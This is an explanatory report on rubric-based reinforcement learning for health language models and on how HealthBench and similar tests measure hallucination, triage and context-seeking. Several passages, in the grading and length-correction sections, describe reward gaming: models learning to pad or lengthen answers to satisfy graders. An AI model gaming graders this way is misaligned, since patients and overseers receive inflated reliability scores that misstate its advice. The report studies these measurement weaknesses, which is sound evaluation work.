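# Measured reliability changes in health models after rubric-based training

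## How rubric-based training works and how reliability in health is measured

Rubric-based training is a form of reinforcement learning in which a language model produces answers, receives a numerical reward for each, and shifts towards the kind of answer that scored higher. The reward comes from a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for one question. A second language model, the grader, marks each criterion as met or not met. Developers were training health models this way by 2025 and have since reported large gains in reliability: fewer invented facts, fewer missed emergencies, better handling of uncertainty, and more questions to the user when important information is missing. Many of the tests behind those reports also use a rubric and a grader, so it is hard to tell whether a model has become more reliable or only better at satisfying graders. It is even harder to tell what the rubrics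 contributed.

Reinforcement learning works well in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the final answer, but a question about a child's fever has no answer key. Developers can train on human preferences instead, but that approach reduces everything people liked or disliked about an answer to one number. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) criticises this as hard to interpret. Rubrics break the judgement into criteria that a doctor can write and a grader can check one at a time.

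### From rubric to reward

Training starts with a prompt, such as a patient's question, and a rubric for that prompt. Who writes the rubric varies. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, an early statement of the method, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a language model draft 7 to 20 criteria per prompt, working from a reference answer. *Baichuan-M2* (Baichuan-M2 Team, 2025) describes the mixed procedure that the Chinese company Baichuan used for its medical model. Language models proposed criteria, clinicians picked the ones that suited each case and gave them whole-number weights from −10 to 10, and another model then learned to produce such rubrics in bulk. A negative weight marks something a response should not do.

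The model in training then answers the same prompt several times, typically sixteen, with enough randomness that the answers differ. The grader (or verifier, when its verdicts feed a training reward) marks each rubric criterion as met or not met for each answer. For a negative criterion such as "recommends an unsafe dose", "met" means that the response did something bad, but the Baichuan team found that its grader often judged whether the answer was good instead of whether it met the criterion. The team therefore wrote separate instructions for positive and negative criteria.

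Next the verdicts become a single number. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give the formula below, where $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $g_k$ is 1 if the grader marks the criterion as met and 0 if not:

$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\,g_k \;+\; \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

The score adds the weights of the positive criteria that the response met to the absolute weights of the negative criteria that it avoided, then divides that total by the sum of all absolute weights. It always lies between 0 and 1.

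The usual algorithm for the final step is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares each response's reward with the average reward of all the sampled responses to the same prompt. Training makes a response more likely if its reward is above the average and less likely if it is below. In the standard version, as given in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), a response's "advantage" is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. The advantage determines the direction and strength of the training update. Because only the comparison within the group matters, GRPO doesn't need the extra model that older methods train to predict expected reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists the memory this saves among GRPO's benefits.

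### A worked example, with two formulas

HealthBench, the test that OpenAI published in 2025 and that most health developers now report, also turns rubric verdicts into a number, but by a different formula. Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026), in *JHealthBench-L*, a Japanese adaptation of the test, state it plainly. The score for one case is the points of all met criteria, negative ones included, divided by the total of the positive points:

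$$S = \frac{\sum_k w_k\,g_k}{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k}$$

Suppose a user with a cold asks whether to take some leftover antibiotics. The rubric has three criteria: the response states that antibiotics do not treat viral infections (+7), it lists warning signs that call for a doctor (+5), and it recommends more paracetamol than the safe daily maximum (−8). The absolute weights add up to 20 and the positive ones to 12. Four sampled responses might come out like this:

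| The response meets | Training reward | HealthBench score | Advantage under GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| the first criterion only | (7 + 8) / 20 = 0.75 | 7 / 12 = 0.58 | +0.29 |
| the first and second | (7 + 5 + 8) / 20 = 1.00 | 12 / 12 = 1.00 | +1.43 |
| all three | (7 + 5) / 20 = 0.60 | (7 + 5 − 8) / 12 = 0.33 | −0.40 |
| none | 8 / 20 = 0.40 | 0 / 12 = 0 | −1.31 |

In the last row, a response with no useful content earns 0.40 in training because it avoids the overdose, but 0 on HealthBench. For any single rubric, though, one formula is a rescaling of the other (here $R = (12S + 8)/20$), so both rank responses identically and standard GRPO gives the same advantages with either.

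The percentage gain depends on the scoring formula. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a small open model and scored the same HealthBench responses with both formulas. The score rose from 0.212 to 0.308 under HealthBench's own formula, a relative gain of 45%, and from 0.474 to 0.539 under the training-style formula, a relative gain of 14%.

The table also shows that one grading error can change which response training favours. If the grader overlooks the overdose in the third response, that response's reward rises from 0.60 to 1.00 and its advantage becomes positive, while the safe but incomplete first response falls below the group average. Training would then push the model towards the dangerous answer. Errors this large do occur. *MetaRubric* (2026) reports that graders credited criteria whose content was missing from the response, and that in some cases correcting one such award reversed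 a response's advantage.

Individual HealthBench scores can fall below zero. A response that meets only the overdose criterion gets −8/12, or −0.67. According to Hisada and colleagues, the benchmark first averages over all cases and then clips the average to the range from 0 to 1, so a harmful answer with a negative score lowers the overall score. *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025), in which the company Synduct tests its own medical assistant, includes pseudocode that instead clips each response's score separately. This turns every negative score into a zero, so it can only raise the average, and the increase is largest on difficult cases.

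### What HealthBench contains

Arora and colleagues at OpenAI released HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations, in May 2025. Some have a single message and others several turns, but all end with a user message that the model must answer. OpenAI worked with 262 physicians from 60 countries, and the material covers 26 specialties and 49 languages, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. The physicians wrote 48,562 criteria in total. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), which presents a comparable Chinese benchmark, reports a median of 11 per conversation. Each criterion has a weight between −10 and 10. Roughly 70% of the criteria reward content and 30% penalise errors, an imbalance that affects what models learn from such rubrics.

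Every conversation belongs to one of seven themes. Three directly concern reliability: emergency referrals, context-seeking, and responding under uncertainty. The others are global health, health data tasks (such as summarising notes), tailoring language to the user's expertise, and depth of response. Each criterion falls under one of five axes: accuracy, completeness, context awareness, communication quality, and instruction following. A developer can therefore report an overall score, a score for emergencies, or a score for accuracy across all themes, and one can rise while another falls.

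Developers' announcements often cite two subsets of HealthBench. HealthBench Consensus contains 3,671 conversations covered by at least one of 34 general criteria that several physicians agreed on. HealthBench Hard contains 1,000 conversations on which the leading models of early 2025 did badly. According to the Baichuan team, no model scored above 0.32 on it at release, and many scored zero.

When OpenAI launched the benchmark, it reported overall scores of 0.60 for its model o3 and 0.32 for the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Physicians who wrote answers without AI help scored below the models, but OpenAI cautioned that doctors do not normally write chat-style replies to medical questions. That caution deserves more weight than the physicians' low scores. Zheng and colleagues asked physicians to answer 285 cases from their own benchmark, and other physicians judged that the answers met only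 34% of the criteria. A rubric score measures how much of a list a response covers, and busy clinicians leave most of the list unsaid, so the unmet criteria should not all be read as medical errors.

### How well the grader agrees with physicians

OpenAI's GPT-4.1 grades responses on HealthBench. To check its grading, OpenAI collected 60,896 verdicts from 186 of the physicians on 29,511 cases, each pairing one response with one criterion, and measured their agreement with GPT-4.1's verdicts using macro-F1. The F1 for a verdict combines how often a grader is right when it gives that verdict with how many of the true instances it finds. Macro-F1 averages the F1 for "met" and the F1 for "not met" with equal weight. Because physicians marked 77% of the criteria as met, a grader that always answered "met" would be right 77% of the time, but the equal weighting would limit its macro-F1 to about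 0.44.

GPT-4.1, OpenAI's grader, scored 0.709 for agreement with physicians. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, an outside audit of Google's AI-written search summaries, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) repeated the check on 3,000 of the cases and got 0.707. Physicians compared with each other scored 0.681 on the same cases. These results support OpenAI's claim, on its own data, that its grader agrees with physicians about as well as physicians agree with each other.

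Physician agreement is a low standard, though. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) found that physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. They disagreed most often on context-seeking (30.0%) and emergency referrals (25.8%), two of the areas in which developers report their most striking gains, and least often on expressions of uncertainty (19.2%). Very little of the disagreement came from individual physicians being strict or lenient. Physicians agreed on clearly good and clearly bad answers but disagreed on borderline ones, and neither the specialty nor the wording of the criterion predicted that disagreement.

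OpenAI's comparison with physicians also covers only the 34 general criteria of the Consensus set. Of the 41,180 criteria that Agnoli and colleagues used in their own grading, 85% were each specific to one conversation, and the comparison does not cover criteria of that kind. Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. Mahmoud and colleagues compared several graders with medical experts on about 3,200 prompt-specific verdicts from a different collection and found macro-F1 between 0.76 and 0.81, higher than on HealthBench, but they included only criteria with positive weights. Hisada and colleagues, working with physicians in Japan, found F1 scores of 0.667 to 0.674 for their graders on a small set of items where the physicians agreed with each other at 0.728. They also added a second grader whenever the first came from the same developer as the model under test. HealthBench has no such safeguard when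 GPT-4.1 grades other OpenAI models.

When comparing two models, systematic grading errors matter more than random ones, which mostly cancel over thousands of criteria. If the grader used in training tends to credit vague or padded answers, the model will learn to produce them, and its score will rise on any test whose grader has the same tendency.

### Four kinds of reliability

*Hallucination* means stating something false or unsupported as if it were fact. The hallucination rate can be a share of claims or a share of responses. If ten responses contain twenty claims each, and only four of them contain a false claim, one each, the rate is 2% of claims but 40% of responses. A model can also lower its rate per claim without making fewer errors, by adding safe, true statements.

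Checking whether a claim is false also differs from checking whether it is unsupported. A fact verifier splits a response into single claims and checks each against outside sources, which usually establishes only whether a source backs the claim. Agnoli and colleagues ran one on Google's summaries and found no relation between how well the cited pages supported a summary and its accuracy under the physicians' rubrics. The verifier judged 47.1% of the checkable statements to be supported, but the estimate rose to 56.7% after the researchers corrected for errors they had found by hand in a sample of 100. A reported change of a few points in a hallucination rate can easily be smaller than the verifier's error.

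*Triage accuracy* is the share of cases in which a model recommends the right level of urgency, from home care to an ambulance. Under-triage means advising less urgent care than the case needs, and over-triage means advising more. A useful report gives both rates, because a model that sends everyone to the emergency department never under-triages. HealthBench grades what a response contains. One of its rubrics, for a haemophilia patient with an uncontrolled bleed, gives 10 points for telling the user within the first two sentences to call for help and takes off 10 for failing to direct the user to emergency care. These criteria are sensible, but they don't measure how accurately a model sorts a mix of mild and severe cases.

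*Calibration* is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. When a well-calibrated model gives answers with 80% confidence, about 80% of them are correct. HealthBench does not measure calibration in this sense. Its uncertainty theme grades whether a response hedges where the evidence is weak, which is a judgement about wording. A model could hedge wherever physicians expect it to and still have stated confidence levels that are far from its actual accuracy.

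*Context-seeking* means asking the user for missing information that would change the advice. Asking many questions in reply to every message makes a model more tiresome to use without making it safer. Missing context and ambiguity partly explain the low agreement among physicians on this behavior. Borgohain and Mariathas found that the odds of disagreement were about two and a half times as high when a conversation had either problem, whereas genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. HealthBench also grades only one reply per conversation, so it can measure whether a model asked a question but not whether it would have used the answer well.

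### Whose test, and compared with what

Evidence for a reliability gain has three levels of strength. The weakest is a *developer-graded result*, where the model's developer chose the test, ran it and supplied or selected the grader. OpenAI's launch scores for o3 are an example. Such results can be correct, and developers often have data that nobody else has, but they also decide which measurements to publish.

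In a *same-grader rerun*, an outsider runs the model on the developer's benchmark with the same grader. This guards against arithmetic mistakes and favourable settings, such as the case-by-case clipping described above. It does not guard against a grader that rewards the wrong thing, because the rerun repeats all the grader's errors.

An *independent test* is one in which outsiders write the cases, run the model and judge the answers. Only this kind of test can show that a gain extends beyond the measure the developer had in mind. But independent tests tend to be small, and by the time one is published the developer has often moved on to a newer model. Some results fall between grades, as when a developer hires physicians to compare its own models. The grade also depends on whose model is being tested. HealthBench is a developer's own test when OpenAI scores GPT-4.1 on it, but an outside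 test when Agnoli and colleagues use it to score a Google product.

To replicate a reported gain, outsiders need to put both the older and the newer model through the same test under the same conditions. If they test only the new model and it handles 90% of the emergencies correctly, a hospital learns something useful about that model, but the previous version might have done just as well. Testing both is difficult, particularly after a developer has withdrawn the older model.

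To credit the gain to rubric-based training, researchers must also compare the model with one trained the same way but without the rubrics, because new models usually differ from old ones in many ways at once. Baichuan-M2, for example, went through additional training on medical texts, fine-tuning on two million examples, reinforcement learning on questions with fixed answers, reinforcement learning with rubrics, and finally practice conversations with a simulated patient. Its high HealthBench score reflects all of these stages, so comparing it with other companies' models cannot show what the rubric stage added.

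In a small controlled comparison, Gunjal and colleagues trained one open model, Qwen2.5-7B, several times on the same kind of HealthBench prompts, varying how the judge arrived at the reward. On 1,000 held-out conversations, the model scored 23.9% when the judge simply rated each answer from 1 to 10, and 31.7% when the judge also had a reference answer to compare with. It scored 35.9% with a machine-written rubric based on reference answers and 34.8% with the physicians' own rubrics. (In these rubric runs, the judge read the whole rubric and gave one overall rating, a variant of the weighted sum.) The machine-written rubric therefore scored 12 points higher than the simple rating and about four points higher than the rating with a reference answer. GPT-4o-mini both assigned the rewards in training and graded the main results, so the experiment is much stronger evidence about what caused the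 higher scores than about whether patients would get better advice.

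## GPT-5: fewer hallucinations and missed emergencies on OpenAI's own benchmark

GPT-5, which OpenAI released on August 7, 2025, brought the first large reliability gain that a developer reported on HealthBench. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety document published with the release, covers several models, including gpt-5-thinking, which reasons at length before answering and succeeded o3, and gpt-5-main, a faster model that succeeded GPT-4o. On HealthBench Hard, gpt-5-thinking scored 46.2%, up from 31.6% for o3, and gpt-5-main scored 25.5%, up from zero for GPT-4o.

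OpenAI also published error rates for three kinds of failure, using parts of HealthBench:

| Model | Hallucinations on hard conversations | Urgent situations | Global health context |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.8% | 20.6% | 13.7% |
| o1 | 11.1% | 18.5% | 7.1% |
| o3 | 12.9% | 3.4% | 6.2% |
| gpt-5-main | 3.6% | 1.8% | 5.3% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 1.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

OpenAI reported that GPT-5 had eight times fewer hallucinations than o3 and more than fifty times fewer errors in urgent situations than GPT-4o. OpenAI graded all of these results itself.

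After GPT-5, OpenAI published the *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) in November 2025 and released GPT-5.2 in December. Later releases include GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The health sections of OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) give benchmark scores but not the three error rates, so they don't show whether the low rates lasted.

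### What counts as an error

All three error rates are based on HealthBench Consensus, where at least two physicians validated each example. The urgent subset covers ambiguous, high-stakes situations, and a model fails if it does not inform the user appropriately. The global health subset tests whether an answer allows for local differences in disease patterns, standard care or access to care. For hallucinations, OpenAI used only conversations in both Consensus and Hard. It calculated each rate by averaging the "relevant" results from a table in the HealthBench paper, but the card does not list those results.

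An error is therefore a criterion that the grader marked as not met. This matters most for the 1.6% hallucination rate, because the grader judged whether each answer met a general criterion and did not split the answer into claims and look them up. An answer can meet that criterion and still give the wrong dose of a drug.

In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often mistakes of that kind lower a HealthBench score. They copied o3's answers to 500 HealthBench questions and had another model insert one clinical error into each copy, such as a wrong dose or a missed contraindication, without changing the rest. Clinicians reviewed 117 of the pairs and judged in about 80% of their reviews that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment. Even so, the two versions most often received the same score. With ties counted as half a win, the original answers had a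 60% win rate against the altered copies, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

Question-specific criteria separated the pairs better (61%) than generic criteria shared by many questions (54%), and GPT-5's error rates are based on Consensus criteria, which are generic. Wrong doses and numerical thresholds were among the errors that changed scores least, although the clinicians agreed that these errors mattered. Rubrics covered under-triage more often, so the figures for missed emergencies are probably more reliable than those for hallucinations.

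The fall from 12.9% to 1.6% could still reflect a real improvement even if the criteria miss many hallucinations. If they caught one in five for both models, the true rates would be higher, but the ratio between them would be the same. The ratio would overstate the improvement if GPT-5 improved more on what the criteria cover than on everything else, as one would expect if OpenAI had trained it on similar criteria.

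### How many failures 0.4% stands for

The card doesn't give the size of any of the three subsets. *Native Probability Outputs for Clinical Triage* (You, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) offers the best available guide to the size of the urgent one. It counts 482 conversations with the emergency-referral theme in the public HealthBench data, and in 453 of them most physicians chose the same category. If the urgent subset is about that large, 0.4% would be two failures.

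With two failures in 482, gpt-5-thinking's failure rate has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.05% to 1.5%. For o3, 3.4% would be about 16 failures, with an interval of 1.9% to 5.3%. These intervals do not overlap, so the improvement is unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is much less certain. One more failure by gpt-5-thinking would change "over eight times fewer" to about five times fewer. Treating the two counts as independent gives a 95% interval of about 2 to about 70 for the ratio of o3's failures to gpt-5-thinking's.

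The true denominator must differ somewhat from this estimate, since no whole number of failures out of 482 or 453 rounds to 3.4%. It could also be much smaller, because if every judgement counts equally, as few as 223 judgements could produce a rate that rounds to 0.4%. One failure in 250, for example, is a rate of 0.4%, with an interval from 0.01% to 2.2%.

The true failure rate for global health could also be higher than the measured 0.0%. The smaller gpt-5-thinking-mini failed 0.5% of the time on the same subset, so it must have failed at least once, and if judgements are weighted equally, there were at least 182 of them. Zero failures in 182 judgements is compatible with a true rate of up to 2%. *Filling in the Clinical Gaps in Benchmark* (2025), which reviewed all 5,000 conversations for use in Japan, also found some criteria that do not fit the country's health system and a few that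 would be medically inappropriate or dangerous there. For example, a criterion might require giving a suicidal user a US or Russian crisis line. Meeting every criterion in this subset is therefore weaker evidence of good advice outside the settings the criteria's writers had in mind.

The hallucination subset has at most 1,000 conversations, because all of them come from Hard, which has 1,000. At that size, the interval around GPT-5's 1.6% would be 0.9% to 2.6%, and with 250 conversations it would be about 0.4% to 4%. Both intervals are far below o3's 12.9%.

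The labels add uncertainty beyond that from sampling. Borgohain and Mariathas found that physicians split on 1.9% of cases even where their verdicts on answer quality were nearly unanimous. An error rate of 0.4% is below that level of disagreement, so this part of the benchmark can show that gpt-5-thinking rarely fails it but can hardly show that a later model is better.

### The factuality grader

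Another set of hallucination figures in the card does come from checking claims. OpenAI gave the models prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations, on all subjects, with web browsing switched on. A grading model with web access then looked for minor and major factual errors in the answers. The share of claims with an error of either kind was 65% smaller for gpt-5-thinking than for o3, and 26% smaller for gpt-5-main than for GPT-4o. In the same two comparisons, the share of answers with at least one major error was 78% and 44% smaller.

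To validate the grader, OpenAI had people independently judge the claims the grader extracted. Their verdicts matched the grader's 75% of the time. OpenAI inspected the disagreements by hand and found that the grader tended to correctly identify more errors than the people did. OpenAI cites this finding as its reason for trusting the grader.

The reason is plausible, since a model that searches the web for every claim may well be more thorough than a person working through a long list. But the card does not state how many disagreements OpenAI inspected or how often the grader was wrong. The human judges also saw only the claims that the grader had extracted, so they could not catch errors in claims it had skipped.

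The 75% figure is also hard to interpret without knowing how many of the claims were false. OpenAI reports only one overall agreement figure, so it is unclear whether the grader errs about equally on the older and newer models.

OpenAI ran a similar check on LongFact and FActScore, two public sets of prompts that call for long factual answers. It used o3 to list the claims in the answers and look them up in batches of ten. The check found less than a fifth as many errors in gpt-5-thinking's answers as in o3's own.

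The gain was much smaller on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, which the models answered without web access. gpt-5-thinking was right on 55% of questions and wrong on 40%, while o3 was right on 54% and wrong on 46%. Most of the difference seems to come from gpt-5-thinking leaving about 5% of questions unanswered, while o3 answered nearly all of them. SimpleQA doesn't represent ChatGPT use well, because users ask broader questions and the model can search. Still, the result suggests that GPT-5 gives fewer wrong answers but doesn't recall many more facts.

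None of these tests has separate results for health. OpenAI later split its factuality results for GPT-5.2 into five domains, which included law, finance and news but not medicine.

### Why the cause is unknown

OpenAI published no ablation (a repeat of the training with one ingredient left out) for GPT-5's health results. GPT-5 was a new model, and OpenAI trained it to browse more effectively than o3 and to state fewer falsehoods when relying on its own knowledge. OpenAI also introduced "safe-completions", a form of safety training that evaluates the content of the answer instead of teaching the model to refuse certain requests. Any of these changes could have improved medical answers.

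Reasoning before answering cannot by itself explain the drop in error rates. The older o1 was already a reasoning model, yet it failed in 18.5% of urgent cases, hardly better than GPT-4o. The newer gpt-5-main does not reason at length, but it failed in only 1.8%, about half of o3's rate. Something else that changed between the generations must have mattered a lot. Better data, safe-completions and rubric-based rewards are all candidates, but the published comparisons cannot separate their effects.

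OpenAI has disclosed very little about the use of rubrics in training these models. The card's training section lists broad sources of data, such as public web pages and material from partners, users and human trainers, and explains that the models learn to reason through reinforcement learning. The health section describes only tests. Neither section mentions rubrics as a training reward or rules them out. The training sections for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 are much the same.

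Elsewhere in the GPT-5 card, OpenAI is more specific about what it rewarded in training. To reduce sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with users too readily), it scored responses for sycophancy and used the score as a reward. It also rewarded gpt-5-thinking for admitting that it could not complete an impossible task. OpenAI already owned thousands of physician-written health criteria that would have suited the same purpose. It may well have used them or similar criteria, but this is a guess. If it did, the error rates partly measure how well GPT-5 learned those criteria.

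### Reruns by outsiders

Other researchers have obtained scores close to OpenAI's. *HealthBench-Psych* (2026), a study of the benchmark's mental health conversations, reran GPT-4.1 on all 1,000 Hard conversations and reported a score of 0.157, compared with OpenAI's published 0.16. Farrow and colleagues got 0.61 for o3 on their 500 questions, close to the 0.60 that OpenAI reported for the full set. These reruns make a simple scoring mistake unlikely, at least for the older models.

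*Baichuan-M3* (Baichuan-M3 Team, 2026), the report on the Chinese developer Baichuan's third medical model, lists GPT-5.2-High (GPT-5.2 at a high reasoning setting) at 63.3 on HealthBench and 42.0 on HealthBench Hard. OpenAI reports the same two scores for GPT-5.2 Thinking. This may not be independent confirmation, because Baichuan may have copied OpenAI's numbers. Answers and verdicts vary from run to run, so an exact match on both scores in a separate test would be a small coincidence.

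In another rerun, *Knowledge-Graph Grounding Helps LLMs Only for Out-of-Training Knowledge* (2026) scored GPT-5.2 at 46.5 on the full benchmark, with GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.6 as judges. That is 17 points below OpenAI's score for GPT-5.2 Thinking but close to its 47.6 for GPT-5.2 Instant, which does not reason at length, so the gap is more likely due to different reasoning settings than to an inflated score by OpenAI. On Consensus, the study measured 90.9, with an interval of 87.4 to 94.4. OpenAI's figures, 94.4 for Instant and 94.5 for Thinking, are at about its upper limit. The "ideal" answers that come with HealthBench scored only about 47 on the full benchmark and 82 on Consensus in the same study. A model that outscores them is probably covering more of the rubric than a good answer needs to.

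Eight months after the launch, OpenAI itself revised the GPT-5 figures. With an updated implementation of HealthBench, GPT-5 scored 41.6 on Hard, not 46.2. OpenAI also began to correct for length, because longer answers have more chances to meet positive criteria and can raise a score without being more useful. An answer of 2,000 characters needs no correction, and on Hard each additional 500 characters costs 3.92 points. GPT-5's answers averaged 2,880 characters, so the correction is

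$$\frac{2880-2000}{500}\times 3.92 \approx 6.9$$

and the score falls from 41.6 to 34.7. The table with these corrections starts at GPT-5 and omits o3. It is therefore impossible to tell from it how much of the original 14.6-point gain came from writing more.

After the correction, GPT-5.1 scored 25.4, GPT-5.2 34.3, GPT-5.4 29.1 and GPT-5.5 31.5. LLM Reference's *HealthBench Hard* leaderboard lists GPT-5.6 Sol at 33.1. None of these successors scored higher than GPT-5, so the jump in August 2025 did not start a trend on this measure. OpenAI's later evidence for its health models comes partly from other sources, including physician panels and monitoring of real conversations.

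Changing the grader did not change which model came first in *HealthBench-Psych*, which used a panel of three judges on 610 conversations. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 led under each judge, including the benchmark's reference grader, so there was no sign that OpenAI's grader put OpenAI's models on top. Five leading models finished in a statistical tie. GPT-5.5 scored 0.624 and GPT-5.6 Sol 0.610, and the other three models came from Moonshot, Anthropic and xAI. All three judges used HealthBench's criteria, however, so any gap in those criteria would affect all of their scores.

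None of these reruns covers the three error rates or compares o3 and gpt-5-thinking on the same test. The closest outside test of the emergency conversations is by You and colleagues, who asked five models, with reasoning off or minimal, to sort the 453 conversations into emergencies, conditional emergencies and non-emergencies. The OpenAI model they call GPT Sol recognised 76% of the conditional emergencies, where the right advice depends on missing details, and sent 3 of the 134 non-emergencies to immediate care. Sorting cases is a different task from writing advice, so the 76% does not contradict the 0.4%. The non-emergency result is useful because OpenAI's card reports missed emergencies but no over-triage rate. Outsiders have since used their own cases to test triage on a later product, ChatGPT Health.

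### Why 1.6% and 29.1% can both be right

Independent tests of medical hallucination report much higher rates than OpenAI does. In *MHB*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) planted traps in medical text to build a benchmark of 4,695 cases with 20,288 rubric criteria. Among the six models they tested, Claude Sonnet 4 had the lowest hallucination rate, at 29.1%, and the highest was 59.0%.

For part of the test, a language model rewrites HealthBench conversations so that each contains a plausible falsehood and ends with a question that invites the tested model to build on it. In one original conversation, a user reports severe chest pain and sweating, and the assistant says to call emergency services. In the altered version, the assistant blames stress and suggests resting at home, and the user asks for the best way to rest. A good answer has to correct the earlier advice. The other part of the test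 uses published case reports and includes a question about how a tumour's "CRHI" should guide treatment, although no such index exists.

Sixty licensed physicians from leading Chinese hospitals checked that the traps were realistic and false and that the criteria matched them. The language model DeepSeek-R1 judged the answers and was also one of the six models tested, though it did not come first. The hallucination rate is the share of criteria that a model's answers failed to meet, so it also counts some omissions. For example, one criterion for the CRHI question requires a discussion of kidney function, so an answer that rejects the fake index but leaves out the kidneys still raises the rate.

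The word "hallucination" thus covers several different quantities, as the following results show:

| Test | Model | What the rate counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's hard-conversation subset | gpt-5-thinking | Consensus criteria not met | 1.6% |
| OpenAI's hard-conversation subset | o3 | Consensus criteria not met | 12.9% |
| Web-search check of HealthBench answers | o3 | answers with a claim flagged as unsupported | 55.3% |
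| Baichuan's fact verifier on HealthBench answers | GPT-5.2-High | claims that the verifier refuted | 2.4% |
| MHB, altered conversations | GPT-4.1 | trap criteria not met | 35.7% |
| MHB, case reports | GPT-4.1 | trap criteria not met | 53.3% |
| MHB, both parts | Claude Sonnet 4 | trap criteria not met | 29.1% |

The two o3 rows use the same benchmark, but their rates differ by a factor of four. The higher rate comes from Farrow and colleagues, who ran a web-search fact-checker on 380 pairs of answers in which inserting an error had not changed the rubric score. The fact-checker flagged at least one claim in 55.3% of the original answers. Nobody verified those flags, so some are surely false alarms, but an answer with dozens of claims can easily contain one weak statement and still meet a general accuracy criterion.

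The difficulty of the questions explains most of the remaining gap between 1.6% and 29.1%. Hard conversations involve complicated medicine or incomplete context, while MHB's cases were designed to make a model repeat a falsehood. A model could answer nearly all the hard conversations acceptably and still repeat the falsehood in a third of MHB's cases. The material matters even within MHB, where Claude Sonnet 4's rate was 16.5% on the altered conversations and 34.6% on the case reports.

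Neither rate measures how often patients receive false information, since ordinary users seldom ask questions as difficult as those in Hard or as misleading as those in MHB. MHB also cannot be used to check the improvement OpenAI reported, because Lu and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 but not o3 or GPT-5.

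## GPT-5.5 Instant: physician panels and monitoring of real conversations

OpenAI supported its claims about GPT-5 almost entirely with automatically graded tests. For a later model, GPT-5.5 Instant, it added physicians' ratings and data from real conversations. GPT-5.5 Instant became ChatGPT's default model for free and paying users on May 5, 2026, and it does little reasoning before answering. In June, OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) announced "a substantial step forward in health", including better recognition of urgent cases and more questions about missing context. More than 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health and wellness, so even a small change in the free model's error rate affects many of them.

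### Rubric scores

HealthBench supplies part of the evidence, along with HealthBench Professional, which OpenAI describes as an evaluation of model capability and safety for clinician use cases. Physicians wrote the rubrics for both, and OpenAI ran the tests. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) lists length-corrected scores for four successive Instant models:

| Test | GPT-5.1 Instant | GPT-5.2 Instant | GPT-5.3 Instant | GPT-5.5 Instant |
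|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 49.6 | 50.6 | 49.6 | 51.4 |
| HealthBench Hard | 21.6 | 23.3 | 20.2 | 22.9 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 95.2 | 94.9 | 94.6 | 94.7 |
| HealthBench Professional | 37.6 | 35.7 | 32.9 | 38.4 |

OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 Instant scored higher than GPT-5.3 Instant, the model it replaced, by 1.8 points on HealthBench, 2.7 on Hard and 5.5 on Professional. Much of this improvement reverses an earlier drop, because GPT-5.3 Instant had the lowest score of the four Instant models, or tied for lowest, on every test. Compared with GPT-5.1 Instant, which came out six months earlier, GPT-5.5 Instant gained only 0.8 points on Professional, and it scored slightly lower than GPT-5.2 Instant on Hard.

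The score on Consensus, the source of the three error rates OpenAI published for GPT-5, barely changed. This result therefore does not support the claim that the new model recognises urgent cases better, although a score near 95 leaves little room for improvement.

The published scores don't support OpenAI's further claim in June that GPT-5.5 Instant performs about as well as its frontier models "on an aggregate of health evaluations". OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the slower GPT-5.5 Thinking scores 51.8 on Professional and 31.5 on Hard, which is 13.4 and 8.6 points above GPT-5.5 Instant. The aggregate may include other tests on which the two models are closer. OpenAI may also have meant a newer version, because its August system card, *GPT-5.6* (2026), mentions a "June Update" of GPT-5.5 Instant. The health table in that card repeats the May scores.

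### The physician panel

OpenAI asked physicians to write replies to representative health conversations, with unlimited time and internet access but no AI. Other physicians compared these replies with answers from GPT-5.5 Instant and older models, reviewing 3,500 responses. The reviewers considered accuracy, communication, completeness, instruction following and how much a response would help with a health decision. OpenAI reports that they rated GPT-5.5 Instant's answers above those from both the older models and the physicians.

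The reviewers also recorded specific failures. Compared with both the physicians and the older models, GPT-5.5 Instant less often missed a red flag (a sign of something dangerous), missed a needed referral to care, or failed to ask for needed context. It was also better at tailoring advice to local healthcare. The text of OpenAI's announcement gives the direction of these differences but not their size.

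The panel review is better evidence of improvement than the rubric scores, because physicians reviewed old and new models in the same exercise. But OpenAI recruited the physicians and chose the conversations. It does not say how many physicians took part, how often they agreed, or whether they knew which answers came from a model. Agreement matters because physicians checking HealthBench answers disagreed most often about context-seeking and emergency referrals, the subjects of two of the panel's main findings. Hiding who or what wrote each answer would help, though length and layout can still reveal that a chatbot wrote it.

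A representative sample of health questions also contains few emergencies. Suppose the 3,500 responses came in equal numbers from five sources, and one source missed a red flag in 2% of its answers. That would be 14 cases in 700, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.2% to 3.3%. A model that missed 7 would not differ significantly from one that missed 14. Without the actual counts, readers cannot tell whether the panel found a large drop in missed red flags or a difference of a few cases.

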